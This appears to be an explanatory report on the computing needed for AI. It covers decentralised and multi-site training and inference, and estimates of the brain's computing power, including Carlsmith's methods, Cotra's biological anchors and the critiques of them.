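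Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of the machines only generate attempts. They receive new parameters from time to time and send back text, and they can keep working with parameters that are a few updates old. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Slow connections still matter, since sending the model's 64 GB of parameters over a home connection would take 1.4 hours.

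### How far behind the frontier these runs are

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not narrow this gap, since Grok 4 took about 1,050 times as much computing to train as Covenant-72B did.

Epoch AI doesn't think connection speed will be the main obstacle. It estimates that better compression alone would have allowed a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, which would justify about 64 times as much training compute. Covenant-72B partly supports this estimate. It is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but it was trained on about the same amount of text, so it took only eight times the compute.

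Gathering enough machines is harder. The computing used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table kept up that pace. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience 40B, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1.

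Epoch AI also looked at how large such networks might become. Folding@home at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for a site able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would have to offer a comparable reward. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

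### One company with several sites

A company that owns several sites avoids most of these problems because it can connect the sites with its own fibre and keep the machines running. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in one building. Since Llama 4, it has run single training jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings (Li, Golden and colleagues, *ScaleAcross Explorer*, 2026).

Meta did this without DiLoCo. Chips in different buildings exchange exact corrections at every step, because Meta doesn't want the network to affect how a model learns. They also exchange parameters, which the training method divides among them. Most of this communication can happen while the chips are calculating. Chips that share the work inside a layer communicate much more, so Meta keeps them in one part of a building. Only 11.3% of all traffic passes between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of messages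 between buildings have a delay under 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Messages on the public internet take hundreds of times longer.

Limits on power supply are pushing companies to spread training across more distant sites. Meta expects future models to need millions of chips, more than the electricity grid can support in one place. Its next sites may be over 200 kilometres apart. Data would take up to several milliseconds to travel between them, and the links would have at most an eighth of the capacity that the chips could use. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

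Very large runs may need looser coordination even within one site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips starts to limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly twice what Colossus 2 could perform in 90 days. Larger batches could raise that limit because the chips would exchange corrections less often.

Frontier training therefore doesn't have to happen in one building, or perhaps even in one region. But spreading it over several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips or the amount of power it needs.

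### Running one model across many machines

A group of people can also work together to run a trained model that is too big for any one of their computers. Petals, a system released in 2022 by researchers in the BigScience collaboration, lets volunteers do this by giving each machine a few of the model's layers. The first machine runs a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the next token.

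Very little data moves between the machines. In a model like Covenant-72B, the result passed on for each token is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A home connection can send that in just over a millisecond. The connection's delay matters much more. If a token makes ten hops of 50 milliseconds each, it takes at least half a second, which limits one user to two tokens per second. At that rate, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 83 minutes. A connection with more capacity would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from distance and from equipment along the route.

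Larger models need more machines and therefore more hops. Kimi K3 takes up 1,561 GB, so it would need at least 66 gaming cards with 24 GB each. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token would take 3.3 seconds, and the same answer would take more than nine hours. Speculative decoding could make this a few times faster by checking several drafted tokens on each trip. The machines could also work on many users' questions at once, which would raise the total output but wouldn't shorten anyone's wait. So machines connected over the internet can replace a server for jobs that can run overnight, but not for conversation or long agent work.

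### Many separate copies

The network hardly matters when each machine can hold a whole model. A token is about four bytes of text, so a copy of the model that writes 50 tokens per second produces only 200 bytes per second. A million copies would produce 1.6 gigabits per second, about as much as a few fast home connections can carry.

Teams of agents also exchange text rather than parameters, so their traffic is small too. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof, which averages 13 megabits per second in total. The agents could have worked in many places, as long as each place had enough hardware to run the model.

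That condition limits home computers. A phone can download the 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B in about five minutes at 100 megabits per second and then run it on its own. More phones can make more attempts or divide up a large job, but their copies don't combine into one larger model, so each phone still has only the abilities of a model that fits on it.

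## Comparing machine requirements with the human brain

Nobody knows how capable a model small enough for a phone could become, but the human brain provides some evidence. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, which is twice what a phone uses and 1/500 of what an eight-chip server uses. General intelligence is therefore physically possible in something small that uses little power.

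The brain's example doesn't prove that a digital chip of the same size could do the same work. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a chip has to move data between memory and processor. Engineers also can't copy the brain's method, because they don't know what it is. To estimate hardware needs from the brain, a forecaster has to convert what the brain does into bits and FLOP.

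### Turing, Moravec and McCarthy

Alan Turing (1950) considered how much memory a machine would need to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing favoured the low end. He would have been surprised if the conversation needed more than 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He thought computers were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called the problem "mainly one of programming". At his rate of 1,000 digits a day, 60 people would need about 50 years to write the program, so he suggested building something like a child's mind and teaching it. The 1-bit version of Bonsai 27B takes 3.1 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is 31 times Turing's figure for the conversation but near the bottom of the range he gave for the brain.

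In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec argued that computers were far too slow. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. That was about a million times the power of the PDP-10, a typical computer at a major AI laboratory. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one. He expected that within about ten years, a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a human.

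John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, but he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a large image in about two days, so if speed were all that was missing, researchers should already have been able to show human-like vision in slow motion. McCarthy accepted, however, that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase in power.

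Both were partly right. One H100 performs about a billion times as many operations per second as a PDP-10, but today's models also needed new methods, such as the transformer.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, or 10⁹ per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An earlier version of this calculation, described in Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and gave 10¹³.

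Moravec predicted that machines with this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He was roughly right about speed, since a gaming card now performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Memory is much further behind. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 10¹⁴ bytes in total, which is about 3,000 times the memory of a 32 GB card.

### Carlsmith's four methods

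The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals passing through synapses:

One estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain starts from its synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each handling about 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

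Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning and other kinds of signalling in the brain don't raise the total much.

A second method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate. An image-recognition program from 2019 takes 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten images a second. If 0.1% of the brain does the equivalent work, and fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computing, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.001, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this calculation "very made-up".

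| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that imitate it | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication inside the brain | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit on energy | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need fewer.

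Neuroscience provides only weak support for any of these numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of a worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers had known its wiring since 1986, but by 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

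### The energy limit

The last row of the table comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. At one erasure per FLOP, that is also the limit in FLOP per second. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers erases several bits each time, which lowers the limit to about 10²¹, and the multiplier designs of 2020 lower it to about 10¹⁹. The principle doesn't strictly bound the computing needed to match the brain, because in theory a computation can erase very few bits.

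Today's chips are far from this limit. An H100 running at full speed performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it is about 35 times as efficient. Chip efficiency has been improving by 29% to 41% a year. At that rate, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would match the brain's efficiency between about 2032 and 2036.

A machine doesn't need to match the brain's energy efficiency to be practical. Steven Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour.

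### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4's training took 500 times the central figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, and GLM-5's pretraining took about 7 times that figure. One H100 has almost exactly the brain's estimated speed, but at 40% utilisation it would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s would take a month.

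Training Llama-3 8B took slightly less compute than the central estimate for a person, but the model is far less capable than an adult. So 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough to match an adult with the methods of 2024. Either the brain learns more from each FLOP, or the estimate of its speed is too low, or people start life with advantages that the calculation leaves out.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his work to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first asked how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020. She weighted six answers, each based on something in biology. Epoch AI summarises them:

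| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple estimate of 10²⁴, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

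The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra's formula for the brain-sized networks is

training compute = F × H × D,

where F is the FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking, H is the horizon in seconds and D is the number of examples. She set F at about 10¹⁶ and the number of parameters at about 3 × 10¹⁴. With one example per parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, her median for short horizons. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years.

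Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much computing, given cheaper chips, better methods and higher spending. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It opens with an imagined conversation in which Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that engineers won't produce intelligence the way biology did, so the computing that brains or evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. A new method could cut the requirement by an amount nobody can predict. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

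One reply is that the forecast sets a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive and was never meant to find the exact requirement. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route, so AI could arrive before that training becomes affordable if there is an easier method. This reply works only if the brute-force route would succeed at the estimated scale, which evidence from the brain can't prove.

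Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the main error was in Cotra's forecast of compute growth. She expected training compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She underestimated how quickly methods would improve because she relied mostly on the study of AlexNet. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Growing from there to the medium-horizon figure would take about 21 years at the rate she expected and 11 at the actual rate. Cotra's own date was later than the 21 years imply because she expected growth to slow.

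Alexander also argues that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared and that scaling has stayed fairly predictable. Yudkowsky was probably right that 2052 was too late, but so far the reason is faster progress with known methods.

The models of 2026 also give some reason to doubt the higher anchors. The best ones complete software tasks of 8 to 12 hours half the time. If algorithms have become three times more efficient each year, matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 methods would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. If they have become ten times more efficient each year, it would take about 5 × 10³¹. Both figures are below Cotra's median even for short horizons. However, the length of the tasks a model can complete isn't the same as its training horizon, and Cotra expected short-horizon models to do a lot of useful work.

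### Byrnes's case for a gaming computer

Byrnes thinks the brain's computing sets a low upper limit on the hardware that human-level AI needs. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. The estimate assumes that someone has found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it.

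Byrnes assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second. He allows one FLOP per signal because he thinks a synapse may only perform simple logic such as AND and OR. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is within that range. A full physical model of a transistor needs dozens of settings, but a simulation of a computer can treat it as a switch, and Byrnes suspects that neurons can be simplified in the same way. He also estimates that a brain holds at most about 10¹¹ bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which is about half of the card's memory.

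Yudkowsky has gone further, guessing that a home computer from 1995 might be enough after a hundred or a thousand years of improvement.

Critics of Byrnes's estimate reply that moving data would be a bigger problem than arithmetic. If a machine stores one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses and reads each byte once a second, it has to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads about 10¹² bytes per second, so it would take about 100 cards to read the data fast enough and over 4,000 to hold it. Moving data is already a bigger problem than arithmetic when chips run an ordinary model for a single user.

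Byrnes answers that a program doesn't have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. The brain may use many synapses to store one piece of information because many calculations need it at once. His critics think the extra connections may help the brain learn or compute, even if the information in them would compress well. Nobody can settle this without knowing the brain's algorithm, so a 75% probability that one gaming card would be enough looks too confident.

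Evolution is a reason to doubt that anyone could find and train such a system with little computing. A newborn brain is the product of a very long search, which Cotra estimates took 10¹⁷ times the computing of one lifetime. Byrnes nevertheless thinks a small team could find the essential built-in design by trial and error. The size of the human genome is weak support for this. It contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ synapses, but a short design can still take a long search to find. Turing gives a better argument, which is that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it, while evolution depends on chance mutations.

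People also learn from different data. Someone who read four words per second for 16 hours a day would read about 2.5 billion words in 30 years. GLM-5's training text was roughly 8,000 times as long. But people also learn from sight, touch, the results of their own actions and teachers who correct them, so a machine without these might need more computing to learn the same things. The amount of sensory data can't be the whole explanation, though. Turing pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could still be educated because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions.
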